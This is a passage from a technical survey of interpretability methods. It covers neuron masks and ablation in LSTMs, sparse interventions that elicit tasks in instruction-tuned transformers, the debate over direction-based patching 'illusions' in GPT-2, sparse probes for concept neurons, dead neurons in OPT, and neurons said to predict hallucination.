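These figures are averages over three runs. In five newly trained models with the same architecture, overwriting an average of 4.7 units at the subject flipped 88.7% of verbs, so the result isn't specific to one model.

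The main alternative to Hard Concrete is REINFORCE, which samples binary masks and makes the successful ones more likely, but its gradient estimates are noisy. With the same limit on units, REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to find six units that flipped 87.6% of decisions, while the Hard Concrete search took half an hour to find 4.3 units on average that flipped 92.3%. With a looser limit, REINFORCE flipped 100% of decisions, but it needed 20 units and 5.2 hours.

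When De Cao and colleagues changed units at every word, the search found unit 776 again in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them. It also chose units 79 and 498 in every run, and 630 and 224 in some. These frequencies imply an average of 4.3 units per run, one more than in the three runs above. By Lakretz and colleagues' numbering, the four additional units are in the first layer, where the earlier search had found nothing remarkable.

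When they changed units only at the subject, the search selected neither unit 776 nor unit 988. This is probably because overwriting a unit's activation *h* doesn't change its memory *C*, so at the next word the unit can return to the grammatical number it had stored. The selected units were again all in the first layer, which feeds the second and can influence what the second layer stores. De Cao and colleagues similarly suggest that these units set up a memory that other units or memory values then hold.

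### Control over the verb and ordinary use

De Cao and colleagues conclude that a small group of neurons mediates each phenomenon and plays no other discernible role. But flipping the verb's number by setting these neurons to learned values shows only that they can control it. They might not carry the subject's number when the network runs without intervention.

Suppose a model chooses a plural verb when 2*p* + 5*d* is positive. Unit *p* is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, while *d* is always 0. Setting *d* to 1 on a singular subject changes the total from −2 to 3, and setting it to −1 on a plural subject changes the total from 2 to −3. Overwriting *p* can only bring the total to 2 or −2. The ratio loss rewards the larger shift, so a search limited to one unit would choose *d*, even though *d* contains no information about the subject. Zero ablation identifies the right unit,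 because zeroing *d* changes nothing and zeroing *p* leaves the model without a preference.

The search can select unit *d* even though the unit did nothing in the original run, just as masks made use of silent neurons in VGG-16. The risk grows when the learned values lie outside a unit's normal range. For the pronoun task, many of the learned values were 1.00 or −1.00 to two decimal places, the extremes that an LSTM unit can approach but never reach. Activation patching from a matching sentence with "the boys" instead of "the boy" would be a fairer test. Learned directions in GPT-2 raise a related problem, since they can have a larger effect than copying the whole state.

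The evidence for 776 and 988 is good, because removing either one damages agreement. Their learned values also seem to match their normal behaviour. In one direction, the search set 776 to −1.00 and 988 to 0.19. In the other, it set 776 to 0.52 and 988 to −1.00. Since both units signal their number by going negative, the first pair should produce a plural verb and the second a singular one. (The paper labels the columns "Singular" and "Plural" without explanation, but this reading works if the labels refer to the original verb.)

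The role of units 79 and 498 is less certain. De Cao and colleagues say the earlier search missed the extra units because it was inefficient. But Lakretz and colleagues tested every unit individually and found no others with an exceptional effect. Other units may compensate when one of these is missing, or these units may, like *d*, be able to influence the verb's form without normally determining it. Removing them together and measuring agreement would help to distinguish these explanations.

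The mask also leaves out units that the model uses. Removing the ten units that tracked the most recent noun together damages agreement on easy sentences, but the verb search reported none of them. All ten were in the second layer, where the search reported only units 776 and 988. Because the search looks for the fewest units that can flip a decision, it can omit others that contribute to it.

### What the KL penalty rules out

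A low KL divergence means that the intervention didn't flip the verb by damaging the model's predictions in general, which the penalty discourages. It also means that the information the chosen units carried mattered little to the other predictions on the tested sentences, since replacing the units with constants removed that information and those predictions barely changed.

The protection is only partial because the penalty is an average. A value of 0.075, in natural-log units, could mean that a 50:50 choice between two words becomes 69:31 at every position, or that one position in seven changes from 50:50 to 90:10 and the others don't change.

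The penalty also seems to cover only the task's template sentences. Those for verb agreement draw on 20 ordinary nouns, 15 verbs and a few dozen other words. A unit that also helps to close quotation marks or track dates could look perfectly specialised for agreement on these sentences. Measuring the KL divergence on Wikipedia text would be a much better test of whether the units have other roles.

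De Cao and colleagues found that the penalty hardly changed the number of units or the success rate, and took this as a sign that the units were naturally specialised. For changes at the subject, the KL divergence was low even without the penalty, which supports them. For verb changes at every word, the penalty reduced it by almost two-thirds, so the choice of units or values must have mattered. (Their discussion of the verb task quotes the pronoun task's figures, which make the reduction look smaller.)

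The verb and pronoun searches selected no units in common. This is weak evidence that the units are specialised, because random groups this small would also rarely overlap among 1,300 units.

### Eliciting tasks in current language models

A recent method finds similarly small controlling sets in transformers. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) studied three models trained to follow instructions: Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Its "neurons" are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs at the prompt's last token, not the MLP neurons defined earlier.

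A prompt that contains only the word "Ecuador" doesn't tell a model to name the capital, but ten solved examples before it do. Ernst and colleagues recorded each neuron's average activation with and without ten examples. They then tried to reproduce the effect of the examples by changing a few neurons in a prompt that had none:

$$h_i' = h_i + s_i d_i$$

Here *dᵢ* is the difference between neuron *i*'s two averages, and *sᵢ* is a learned strength that is zero for all but *n* neurons. The search starts with the *n* neurons with the largest product of *dᵢ* and the gradient. It uses a modified gradient, which should estimate the effects more reliably than the ordinary one.

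These first estimates can be wrong because the neurons interact. If the output is the product of two neurons that both equal 1, adding 1 to either alone raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to both raises it by 3. In a translation test on Llama, changing some of the 16 neurons with the highest estimated effects lowered the correct answer's score. The search therefore re-estimates the effects after each change, for up to 50 steps, and can swap neurons in and out. Ernst and colleagues ran it from ten starting points.

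They tested 12 tasks. In six, the answer was already in the prompt, such as picking the fruit out of three words. In the other six, such as naming a country's capital, the model had to supply the answer. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was correct.

| Model | Answer in the prompt? | No change | 8 neurons | 64 neurons | 64 neurons, first estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
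| Llama 3.2 | yes | 28% | 79% | 98% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 | no | 2% | 63% | 75% | 66% |
| Qwen 3 | yes | 3% | 76% | 98% | 65% |
| Qwen 3 | no | 4% | 54% | 73% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 | yes | 13% | 70% | 97% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 | no | 1% | 51% | 72% | 69% |

In Llama and Gemma, eight neurons are about 0.01% of those available. The last column is a control that keeps the first selection and gives all its neurons the same strength. Another control also used the ordinary gradient. The full method beat both almost everywhere, except in the bottom row, where the simpler control reached 77%. The full method's advantage doesn't seem to come from greater total strength, since neither the refined nor the unrefined interventions were consistently stronger in total.

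These results are better evidence of a model's abilities than a flipped verb is. The added values are the same for every country, but the right capitals differ, so the neurons can't be supplying the answers. They must be switching on something the model can already do with whatever country it reads. The method also can't select a neuron that never changes, like *d* in the example above, because its difference *dᵢ* would be zero and no strength could alter it. However, the method can still amplify a tiny difference into a large one.

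Adding activity to the 64 neurons is enough to start a task when the prompt contains no examples and the rest of the model is intact. But a model that has seen ten examples might use other neurons as well, or instead. To test this, a researcher could remove the activity that the examples produce in the 64 neurons, by holding them at their no-example averages during a run with ten examples, and see whether accuracy falls.

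The search also has nothing like De Cao and colleagues' KL penalty, and the interventions can have obvious side effects. When Ernst and colleagues changed 32 neurons in Qwen to elicit the past tense and asked whether Annie Ernaux's books were good, the model repeated one past-tense sentence over and over.

They suspected that the set of 32 neurons both copied the input and changed its tense. To separate these functions, they ran the search on a pure copying task with 2,048 neurons, and 23 of the 32 were also in that set. Changing only those 23 made the model copy words correctly 92% of the time but produce the past tense only 3% of the time. Changing the other nine produced the past tense 37% of the time, compared with 85% for all 32, and caused less copying in free text.

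## Patching that activates a dormant pathway in GPT-2

In the last section, a search could use unit *d*, which was always 0, to flip a verb because it was free to choose the unit's new value. Activation patching seems to rule this out, since it copies values from a run on a real input and *d* is 0 in that run too. But this protection fails when researchers patch along a direction instead of patching single neurons, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

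### Patching along a direction

A network may spread a concept over many neurons that also serve other purposes, so researchers often look for a direction instead of a neuron. A direction *v* is a list of weights, one per neuron, whose squares add up to 1. The amount of *v* in an activation vector *h* is the weighted sum *v*·*h*. Patching along *v* replaces this amount in one run (the base) with the amount from another (the source), and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged:

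$$h_{patched} = h_{base} + (v \cdot h_{source} - v \cdot h_{base})\, v$$

If *v* has a weight of 1 on one neuron and 0 on the rest, this is ordinary patching of that neuron. Otherwise, the patch can change every neuron with a nonzero weight, including neurons whose activations are the same in both runs.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a common way to find *v*. *RAVEL* (2024) describes a method that rotates the activation vector into new coordinates and treats the first *k* as the concept. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until copying those *k* coordinates from the source gives the answer expected when the concept changes. With *k* = 1, the result is a single direction.

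### A network with three neurons

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network whose output equals its input *x*. It has three hidden neurons, *h₁* = *x*, *h₂* = 0 and *h₃* = *x*, and its output is 2*h₂* + *h₃*, so only *h₃* carries the signal to the output. Neuron *h₁* is disconnected, because its value never affects the output. Neuron *h₂* is dormant, which here means that copying its value from another real input changes nothing, but setting it to some other value would change the output.

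Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 3:

| Patched | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h₁* | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h₂* | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h₃* | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| equal mix of *h₁* and *h₂* | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| all three | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |

The equal mix is the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The component along this direction is 1/√2 in the base run and 3/√2 in the source run. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 times the direction, or (1, 1, 0). The change in *h₁* has no effect, but the change in *h₂* adds 2 to the output, raising it to 3. Patching *h₃* gives the same output, though this patch leaves *h₃* unchanged.

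Patching either neuron alone would not have changed the output, because the two inputs differ in *h₁* but not in *h₂*, and the output depends on *h₂* but not on *h₁*. Patching a mix of the two changes *h₂* in proportion to the difference in *h₁*, which changes the output. With weights of cos *α* and sin *α*, the patch changes *h₂* by cos *α* sin *α* times that difference. The change is largest for an equal mix, at 45 degrees, where it is half the difference in *h₁*.

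### Choosing the right name

To see whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". An earlier analysis had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write into the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP block of layer 8 lies between the two groups, but the analysis found no significant contribution from it.

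Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in that block's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream just after it. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch would make the model answer "John". They mainly measured how much patching decreased the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. This difference averaged about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. A 50% decrease would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1, and a decrease of more than 100% would make the model prefer the wrong name.

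| Patched | Decrease in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP of layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, slightly increased it. The small network shows how this can happen. Patching along the mix of *h₁* and *h₂* activates the dormant neuron, *h₂*. Patching all three neurons leaves it inactive, because its value is copied from the source run, where it is 0 as always. A patch of the whole layer also includes the opposite mix, *h₁* minus *h₂*, which would lower the output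 by 2 and exactly cancel the effect of the first mix.

The third row of the table is the main test for this mechanism. The weights that project the MLP's 3,072 neurons to 768 residual-stream coordinates must map at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity to zero. Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into a part within these disconnected dimensions and a remainder, then patched along the remainder alone. The effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Removing a part that cannot reach later layers should have made little difference if the direction had worked by carrying the name order to them. The disconnected part also distinguished the two name orders much better than the remainder did, as *h₁* does compared with *h₂*.

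The residual-stream direction passed the test. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted as disconnected whatever three of the name-copying heads could not read. They recommend searching in the residual stream because every earlier update to a word position passes through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP block.

They expect similar directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two components exchanging a signal. The block's input carries the signal, so some direction in its neurons will distinguish the two cases. Its output weights can write in almost any direction, so some other direction in its neurons will influence the result. Neither condition requires the block to have learned anything about the task. They also gave the block random weights, trained a direction on its activations, patched along that direction, and added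 the resulting change to the real block's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction had.

### Whether the pathway is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call such directions an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

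They argue that a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part too. A layer's inputs determine how its activations vary, and nothing prevents them from varying along dimensions that later weights map to zero. Even *h₃* fails the removal test by their calculation. The disconnected part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), is (0, −0.4, 0.8), because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), keeps 20% of the effect, raising the output from 1 to 1.4 instead of 3.

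This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, which Wu and colleagues expect to make the result worse for *h₃*. Rescaling instead restores the full output of 3, but it does the same for the mix of *h₁* and *h₂*, whose remainder points the same way. Both directions therefore pass the rescaled test. Without rescaling, *h₃* keeps 20% of the effect and the mix keeps 40%, so the wrong direction scores higher. Wu and colleagues are right that neither version of the test can identify the faithful direction in the small network. The test can separate directions better in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 coordinates instead of one and remainders needn't all point the same way.

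A deeper objection is that neurons aren't the only valid coordinates for describing a layer. The small network's output, *x*, can be written as *x* − *x* + *x*, where the terms are the contributions of the first mix, the opposite mix and *h₃*. On this description, the first mix carries the input to the output just as *h₃* does, and the opposite mix cancels it. Makelov and colleagues concede that the roles in this example depend on the choice of coordinates. In these coordinates, a patch along the first mix reveals a real route through the network, and Wu and colleagues say they would regard a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure". The trigger neurons in backdoored networks show that a route can be unused on ordinary inputs and still matter.

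Wu and colleagues doubt that the GPT-2 experiment is such a case. The patch produced the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, while the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right, and in their own work on another model, patches succeeded about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the name signal, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half of the logit difference, even if the answer rarely changes. They had also patched 100 directions in the MLP at once, which lowered the logit difference by 62% and produced the wrong name 13% of the time. When they patched the disconnected parts and the remainders as separate directions instead of mixtures, the logit difference fell by only 17% and the model gave the wrong name 2% of the time.

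The result with random weights is the best reason not to conclude that the MLP carries the name signal. A direction that exists even when the block has learned nothing can't be evidence of what the block learned. The direction may still describe how the network could respond, as Wu and colleagues maintain, but researchers who want to locate a concept need evidence that the network uses the pathway.

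### Why a part can exceed the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) asked how much of a learned direction's effect comes from the network and how much from the method that found it. As a reference, they used whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation vector at a location from a run on the source input. Because this involves no training, it can transfer only what the network computed there.

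Let Δ be the source activations minus the base activations, and let *w* be the gradient, which gives the change in the output per unit change in each coordinate. For small changes, whole-state patching changes the output by *w*·Δ, and patching along a direction *d* changes it by (*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ). Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to that of the whole:

$$\sum_j (w \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta$$

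A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' effects sum to a negative number. In the small network, the effects add exactly, since the two mixes contribute 2 and −2 and *h₃* contributes 2, which gives the whole's effect of 2. If the effects also added exactly in GPT-2's MLP, everything perpendicular to the learned direction would contribute about −55%, bringing the total to −8%.

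The strongest single direction lies halfway between *w* and Δ, and its effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + |w|\,|\Delta|\big)$$

In the small network this is 4.16, compared with 2 for the whole. A search that always rewards a larger output would choose a direction that raises the output to 5.16 over both *h₃* and the *h₁*–*h₂* mix, although the source input gives only 3.

Whether a search goes that far depends on its training objective. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions in fourteen language models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on up to 90 tasks each. They first patched the output of the last layer at the last word, where patching the whole state has the same effect as replacing the entire input. With the usual cross-entropy objective, which rewards making the source answer more probable, patching along the learned direction had a larger effect than patching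 the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations. The median effect for each model ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect.

They then changed only the objective, penalising the squared difference between the direction's effect and the whole-state effect on each pair of inputs. From the same starting points, the learned directions had effects that differed from the whole-state effect by a median of 3.0%. The original objective therefore caused most of the excess, although the network has to make it possible. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between *w* and the average Δ was 79.7 degrees, which allows a single direction to have about 3.3 times the whole-state effect.

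In earlier layers, they compared learned directions with whole-state patching at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in the six smallest models. Cross-entropy directions had significantly larger effects at 16,489 of these combinations. At 4,300, the learned direction changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with another region. Most of these 4,300 effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input. Holding later attention weights fixed removed 75% of their total, so a direction can apparently work by changing how strongly later layers attend to a position.

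Here too, the effects depended on what the directions were trained to match. Those trained to match the effect of replacing the whole input usually exceeded the local whole-state effect, while those trained to match the local effect came close to it. The formula for the maximum is less reliable in these layers, since at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted limit at 4,894 locations. The comparison with whole-state patching doesn't depend on the formula, because both effects are measured directly.

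Tanyel and Ayvaz's account agrees with Makelov and colleagues' when *w* and Δ are perpendicular. Patching the whole state then has no first-order effect, because the state changes only along Δ, which doesn't affect the output. The direction with the strongest patching effect is an equal mix of the directions of Δ and *w*, at 45 degrees to each, as in the dormant-pathway mechanism.

The accounts differ because Makelov and colleagues define the illusion by its mechanism, while Tanyel and Ayvaz measure how far the effect of patching a direction exceeds that of patching the whole. This excess can occur without a fully disconnected or fully dormant component. Conversely, the *h₁*–*h₂* mix uses a dormant neuron but has no excess, since it changes the output by 2, as the whole does. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 passed Makelov and colleagues' checks, but its 140.7% exceeds the 123.6% for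 the whole residual stream. The direction may well be correct and still overstate how strongly the network uses the name signal.

Makelov and colleagues trained their directions to change the logit difference as much as possible, the kind of objective Tanyel and Ayvaz expect to overshoot. But a different objective would not settle the dispute with Wu and colleagues. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether an effect larger than that of whole-state patching is an illusion or hidden structure, and whether any input can activate these pathways without an intervention.

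### Neuron masks and whole-layer patching

Patching a single neuron changes the output by *wᵢ*Δ*ᵢ* to first order, which is zero if the neuron is disconnected or has the same value in both runs. A mask that copies source values into selected neurons of one layer therefore can't combine a disconnected neuron with a dormant one, as the *h₁*–*h₂* mix does. But masks with learned replacement values can activate a dormant neuron directly, and masks that set neurons to zero across several layers can activate silent neurons by removing their inhibition.

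The protection also disappears if the mask selects rotated coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends DAS with a learned mask that sets how many rotated coordinates to copy, instead of fixing the number in advance. Each coordinate is a mixture of neurons, so copying even one coordinate can activate a neuron whose value is the same in both runs.

Overshooting, however, can also happen with masks on single neurons. Suppose copying three neurons individually changes a score by 3, 2 and −4, and copying all three changes it by 1. A search for the pair with the largest combined effect picks the first two and reports a change of 5. Both are active and connected, so a check for silent neurons would not reveal the problem. Comparing the result with a patch of the whole layer would show that the third neuron normally cancels most of this change.

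That comparison takes little compute, but interpreting it requires the neurons' effects to add up, and they don't when neurons are redundant. With the capped dog score from the VGG-16 section, copying A, B or both from a picture of a dog raises the score by 1. The separate effects total 2 and the combined effect is 1, although neither neuron opposes the other. A small whole-layer effect can mean either that the layer plays no part in the task or that strong contributions from different neurons cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider near-exact cancellation unlikely to be common, but a whole-layer patch alone can't rule it out.

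## Sparse probes for concept neurons in language models

Masks and patches change a network's activations, which can give neurons an influence they don't have in ordinary runs. A sparse probe avoids this problem because it only reads activations. It is a simple classifier that uses the activations of at most *k* neurons to predict whether a concept is present. If it succeeds with a small *k*, those neurons carry information about the concept on unaltered inputs. Testing whether the network uses that information requires an intervention.

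### Training a probe on k neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used sparse probes to look for more than 100 concepts in seven models from Pythia, a family of language models built for research. The concepts included parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people, and the models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

The researcher first labels pieces of text by whether they contain the concept, then records the activations *aᵢ* of the neurons in one MLP block. The probe computes

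$$p = \sigma\Big(c + \sum_{i \in S} w_i a_i\Big), \qquad |S| \le k$$

where *S* is the chosen set of neurons, the weights *wᵢ* and the constant *c* are learned, and the sigmoid *σ* turns the sum into a probability that the concept is present. The researcher repeats this for every layer and tests each probe on new text.

Choosing *S* is hard for the same reason as choosing a mask. For very small sets, Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm that can prove it has found the best set among its candidates. For larger sets, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, retrained it on those, and repeated this from 256 neurons down to one.

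Both methods start by discarding neurons whose average activation differs little between text with and without the concept. This saves time but can lose useful neurons. For example, suppose one neuron's activation is the concept's signal plus some noise, and another's is the same noise alone. The second neuron doesn't predict the concept by itself, but subtracting it from the first leaves only the concept's signal.

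The labelled data matters as much as the search method. A probe for "politician" may find a neuron for people in general if the dataset contains politicians' names and random words, or a neuron that responds to anything political if it contains only names. Probes are also limited to concepts that someone has labelled, unlike methods that group neurons without choosing a concept first.

Gurnee and colleagues scored the probes mainly by F1, as Antoun and colleagues did with Gaperon's features. Its two parts are precision *P* (the share of positive answers that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of the concept's occurrences caught):

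$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The table shows how F1 would change between *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 for four invented ways of representing a concept.

| How neurons represent the concept | Best single neuron: precision | Best single neuron: recall | F1 at *k* = 1 | F1 at *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one neuron fires only on the concept | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| two neurons both do so | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
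| two neurons fire on the concept, and each also fires on a different, equally common phrase | 50% | 100% | 0.67 | 1 |
| two neurons each fire on a different half of the concept's occurrences | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 1 |

If F1 jumps between *k* = 1 and *k* = 2, a single neuron isn't enough, for any of several possible reasons. In the third row, the neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and only the concept activates both. In the fourth, the concept is a union of narrower ones, as "athlete" might be if a network had one neuron for footballers and another for swimmers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking whether the neurons fire together, which they do in the third row but not the fourth.

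That check fails for concepts that combine several others. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender, for whether the person is alive, and for particular sports. Three such neurons would all fire for a living female footballer, but each would have low precision as a detector of that combination. They would look polysemantic even though each has a single clear meaning.

A high F1 at *k* = 1 doesn't mean that only one neuron carries the concept either. In the second row, the two neurons are redundant, like A and B in the first section. The probe picks one, and adding the other doesn't improve F1, so the researcher may never notice it. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the neurons already found and repeating the search.

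### Neurons for French and for "social security"

The clearest single-neuron results were for features of a whole passage, such as its language. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained probes to predict the language from the averages. They found neurons that fired on French text and rarely on anything else. When they ablated one such neuron in the 70-million-parameter model by holding it at zero, the model's loss on French passages rose by an average of 8%, while its loss on other languages was nearly unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating a French neuron raised the loss on French passages by only 0.2%.

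The smaller model has about 12,000 neurons. The larger one has about 524,000, so it has far more room for backup neurons and for neurons that do part of the same task. The probe finds a good French detector in both models, but its F1 score doesn't show that the larger model depends on its detector much less than the smaller model does.

Such context neurons were mostly in the middle layers. One in the 1-billion-parameter model fired on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. These neurons didn't always match the human concept exactly. The French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons didn't fire on comments in the code.

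Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. In early layers, they found many neurons that detected a term almost perfectly in the probe's dataset but fired on many unrelated phrases in a wider range of text. One neuron in the smallest model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", and 16 of its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 examples would badly misunderstand what the neuron responds to.

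Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase tested. This is an example of superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Superposition works well for phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at a given word, so the combinations seldom get mixed up. Indirect evidence from incoming weights and biases suggested that the first quarter of the layers use superposition much more than the rest.

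Precision and recall can also show that a neuron's concept is narrower or broader than the label. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a probe for verbs found a neuron with high precision but low recall. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or some plural ones. A probe for passive verbs found a neuron with high recall but low precision, which fired on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and on participles that describe nouns.

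Larger models may have more high-precision, low-recall neurons as they split concepts into narrower ones. A small model might use one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one might use separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. Larger models represented concepts more sparsely on average, but splitting made some representations less sparse.

Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test data. A neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 score above 0.95 in the probe's dataset, but fewer than half of its activations in the raw counts were on titles. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of title words and 1% of other words. Its precision is 99% if half of the test words come from titles, but 49% if only one in 100 does. Most of the real neuron's other activations were on section headings, so it had a reasonable meaning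 broader than its label.

### Neurons that never fired in 20 million tokens

A probe can't select a neuron that is silent throughout its dataset, because a constant zero predicts nothing. This could exclude many neurons. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded which MLP neurons fired in OPT, Meta's family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, which outputs exactly zero when a neuron is inactive, so they didn't need to choose a threshold for firing.

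In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of text from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit, court opinions, medical abstracts and code. These dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models generally had more of them. The 350-million-parameter model had none, perhaps because it applies normalisation after each block instead of before it.

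Many of the neurons that did fire in the early layers responded to very few tokens (words or parts of words). Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if at least 95% of its activations came from a group of one to five tokens and it fired on at least 95% of the occurrences of each. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. One fired on "school", "schools", "schooling" and their capitalised forms. Detectors that pass this strict test are a small minority, since a single layer of this model has more than 35,000 neurons.

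More than 80% of the token detectors wrote a vector into the residual stream that pointed away from the token they detected. The "school" neuron raised the scores of likely next words, such as "district", and lowered the score of "school" itself. These neurons may help replace the current word's representation with a prediction of the next one. Ablating a "school" neuron could therefore leave more information about "school" in the residual stream.

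Two differences may explain why OPT has dedicated token neurons while Pythia's early layers use superposition. There are far more phrases than tokens, so a network can more easily have a neuron for "school" than one for every two-word phrase. Most of the token detectors were also in models larger than any Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues tested.

Voita and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron in their dead group might be impossible to activate or might respond to something too rare to appear in their data. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in 100 million. OPT's 180 billion training tokens would have activated it about 1,800 times. A sample of 20 million tokens would contain 0.2 activations on average and, if activations were independent, would have an 82% chance of containing none. Rare subjects tend to be concentrated in a few documents, which makes a sample with no activations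 even more likely.

Adding more data doesn't help if the data never contain the concept, as ordinary text never contains Gaperon's Latin trigger. The concept can also be a position in the text rather than a topic. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fired only at the first few positions, so a researcher who discarded the opening words of every document would count them as dead. Finding out whether an apparently dead neuron can fire requires deliberately searching for an input that activates it.

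### Neurons that predict hallucination

A recent dispute over sparse probes concerns hallucination, where a language model gives a plausible but false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *H-Neurons* that fewer than one neuron in 1,000 is enough to predict hallucination. They studied six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

To find these "H-Neurons", they asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its MLP block's output on the words of the answer:

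$$\text{contribution}_i = \frac{\|a_i v_i\|}{\big\|\sum_k a_k v_k\big\|}$$

Here *vᵢ* is the neuron's vector of outgoing weights, as in the first section, and the bars denote a vector's length. Averages of these contributions were the inputs to a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The H-Neurons are those with positive regression weights, which contribute more when the answer is false. The method therefore leaves out any neuron that contributes less when the answer is false, though such a neuron could be just as informative.

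Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on new responses, half of them hallucinated, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. As a control, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the average accuracy over the six models and the smallest advantage in any single model.

| Test questions | H-Neurons | Random neurons | Smallest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
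| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 78.8% | 62.4% | 14.0 points |
| Web searches (NQ-Open) | 68.8% | 57.2% | 8.3 points |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 71.4% | 58.3% | 7.4 points |
| Things that don't exist | 80.9% | 62.3% | −7.5 points |

The negative figure comes from Llama 3.1 8B, whose H-Neurons did worse than chance on questions about invented things. The other five models did well on these questions, but the test may be easier than it looks, because the non-hallucinated responses are presumably refusals and a classifier might only learn to tell a refusal from an answer. For one Mistral model, even a classifier using random neurons reached 80.9%.

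The advantage on biomedical questions suggests that the neurons are not specific to trivia. But all four tests use short factual questions, and predictions transfer less well between more varied tasks. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, selected neurons in a similar way in five models on six tasks, including legal reasoning, moral judgements and finding vulnerabilities in code. They measured the classifiers' AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. The AUROC averaged 0.783 on the task used for training and 0.563 on the others, where 0.5 is chance.

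Some of these tasks define hallucination too loosely. A model that calls safe code vulnerable has made an error, but it hasn't invented a fact. Different kinds of error may well involve different neurons, so the result is better evidence against a universal error detector than against a shared mechanism for made-up facts. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest, as one possible explanation, that the selected neurons store knowledge about a particular subject and the classifiers detect when retrieval fails.

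### Whether the selected neurons are special

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested how much the selection of neurons depends on chance. They studied Gemma 3 4B, one of the original six models, and MedGemma 4B, a related medical model. Their classifiers again predicted hallucination, with AUROCs in Gemma of 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedicine and 0.628 on web searches. They say that their results on trivia and biomedicine exceed the original ones, but they compare two different quantities: how far their AUROC exceeds 0.5, and how much more accurate the original classifiers were than classifiers using random neurons.

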